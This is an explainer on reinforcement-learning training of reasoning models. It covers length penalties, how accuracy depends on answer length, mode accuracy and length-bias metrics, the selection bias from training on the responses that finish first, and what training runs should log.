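Validation scores are hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy depends on length. In the study just mentioned, researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo set out to measure this. They trained many versions of three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying the method and strength of length control and keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. Each update used 64 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. The cap on answer length was 16K tokens, high enough that fewer than 10% of answers exceeded it at the start. All runs for a given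 model and task had the same number of updates.

One of the methods, ALP, subtracts this penalty from the reward for an answer of L tokens:

β · L · max(a, 1/G)

Here, a is the model's success rate on the prompt, G is the group size, and β sets the strength of the length penalty. With groups of 16, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a prompt the model always solves as on one it never solves. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training with token averaging.

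For the distilled model, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four maths benchmarks and two programming benchmarks, and the peak remained when the researchers compared runs after equal GPU time instead of equal updates. Other models did not always show this peak. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length throughout, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

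This makes a steady validation score weaker evidence than it looks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, shorter answers went with higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and lower accuracy on AIME 2025. A collection rule that shortened this model's answers might therefore seem helpful to a team that tested only on the first. (The analogy is loose, since a penalty and a biased batch needn't shorten the same answers.)

Two further measures help explain the peak. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of answers that differ from the most common one. In the following invented example, a short-answer model and a long-answer model each try two problems many times:

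| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 90% correct | 70% correct, the rest scattered |
| Problem 2 | 45% correct, 50% agree on a wrong answer | 50% correct, the rest scattered |
| Average accuracy | 67.5% | 60% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 30% | 40% |

Average accuracy falls even though the long-answer model's most common answer to both problems is now correct, as in the study's majority-vote results. Validation already samples many answers per problem, so logging mode accuracy takes almost no extra work and could show a loss of reasoning ability that average accuracy does not.

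The study also tracks the gap between correct and wrong answers:

(mean length of correct answers − mean length of wrong answers) / mean length of all answers

The researchers use "length bias" to mean the gap in length between correct and wrong answers, which is negative when wrong answers are longer. The term describes the outputs, not a tendency of the training procedure to favor longer or shorter answers. The gap became strongly negative in the study's unstable run with GRPO's division by answer length.

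Pooling prompts can give this measure the wrong sign. Suppose correct answers average 1,000 tokens on easy prompts and 10,000 on hard ones, while wrong answers average 800 and 8,000. Correct answers are longer in both cases, with gaps of +0.21 and +0.24. But at the success rates given earlier, most correct answers come from easy prompts and most wrong answers from hard ones, so the pooled gap is −0.80. Wang and colleagues found prompts of both types when building DARTS, which is another reason to compute the gap for each prompt before averaging.

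### Comparing first-finished and complete batches directly

The most useful experiment would train two copies of a model, one on complete batches and one on only the responses that finish first, then validate both on the same problems without cancelling any responses. Very few developers have published such an experiment, and the two closest examples have conflicting results.

In zhaochenyang20's test, dropping the slowest 20% of requests left the validation score in line with the baseline. Cancellation was off during validation, so the comparison is fair, but the description gives no scores. The test also used GSM8K, which is an easy case because its problems rarely need long reasoning.

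In the other example, a SortedRL run without pools on logic puzzles, training on the first answers to finish kept the validation score below half of what ordinary training reached. This selection was much more severe than dropping a fifth of each batch, because the system loaded many prompts and took only the first few answers that were ready. The puzzles also varied more in difficulty. Together, the two results suggest that mild selection on short tasks does little harm and that severe selection can stop learning. Neither result covers mild selection on tasks with very long outputs, the case that matters most to developers of reasoning models and agents.

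Gholipour and colleagues report only training reward for TAILROLL, so their results don't show how it affects held-out scores. In a 300-step run, average reward over the last 40 steps was 0.763 with their full system and 0.761 without it. They didn't measure how often the system stopped an answer in that run, but when they replayed answer lengths from the same source, it stopped one about every 17 steps. If the rate was similar in the 300-step run, the nearly equal rewards show only that stopping answers this rarely doesn't lower training reward. On competition maths with a 16K cap, reward over the last 20 steps was 0.864 with the system and 0.841 without it. These are also training rewards, and the runs weren't repeated.

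*RollVerify* (2026) compares complete batches with partial rollouts, where the concern is old tokens rather than missing answers. Its method adds a verification step that changes the generations. Accuracy matched that of GRPO on complete batches and beat that of plain partial rollouts, while the compute used at a length of 64K tokens fell from 261 to 137 GPU-days. The curves for RollPacker, APRIL and DORA also stay mostly close to those for synchronous training, but these systems return to slow prompts or finish slow answers, so their curves can't show what happens when a system does neither.

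### What to log

The first thing to record is the length of every generation the system starts and of every generation that enters the loss. If the log uses a cancelled generation's length at cancellation as its final length, it will understate the length of the started generations, and the gap between the two groups will look too small.

Drop rates should be measured separately for each family of tasks, because a full batch hides them, as it did in T1. If a system launches 560 attempts and cancels 48, a family with 56 attempts would lose about 5 by chance, give or take 2, so a loss of 7 in one step means little. But an average loss of 7 over 20 steps adds up to 140, compared with the 96 expected by chance, give or take 9, which is hard to explain without selection.

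Breaking down reward by answer length can reveal the false link between the two that worried Upstage's engineers. A team can check for this link by comparing the rewards of short and long answers to the same prompt, both among the outputs that entered training and among all outputs that finished. The same log should include the cut-off rate and the share of outputs discarded as stale, since cut-offs and discards can both remove long answers even when the cancellation count is zero.

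A team can also measure the selection directly by switching it off for, say, 20 steps. At each step, the system launches its usual 560 attempts, waits for all of them and marks the 48 it would have cancelled. The trainer then updates on a random 512 of the 560, so these steps don't add to the bias. The 20 steps yield 960 marked attempts with complete lengths and real rewards, enough to estimate their success rate to within about three percentage points. If they succeed about as often as the other attempts at the same prompts, the rule is probably doing little harm at that stage. The team needs to repeat the test as the model's answers grow longer, because the same rule will then drop different attempts.
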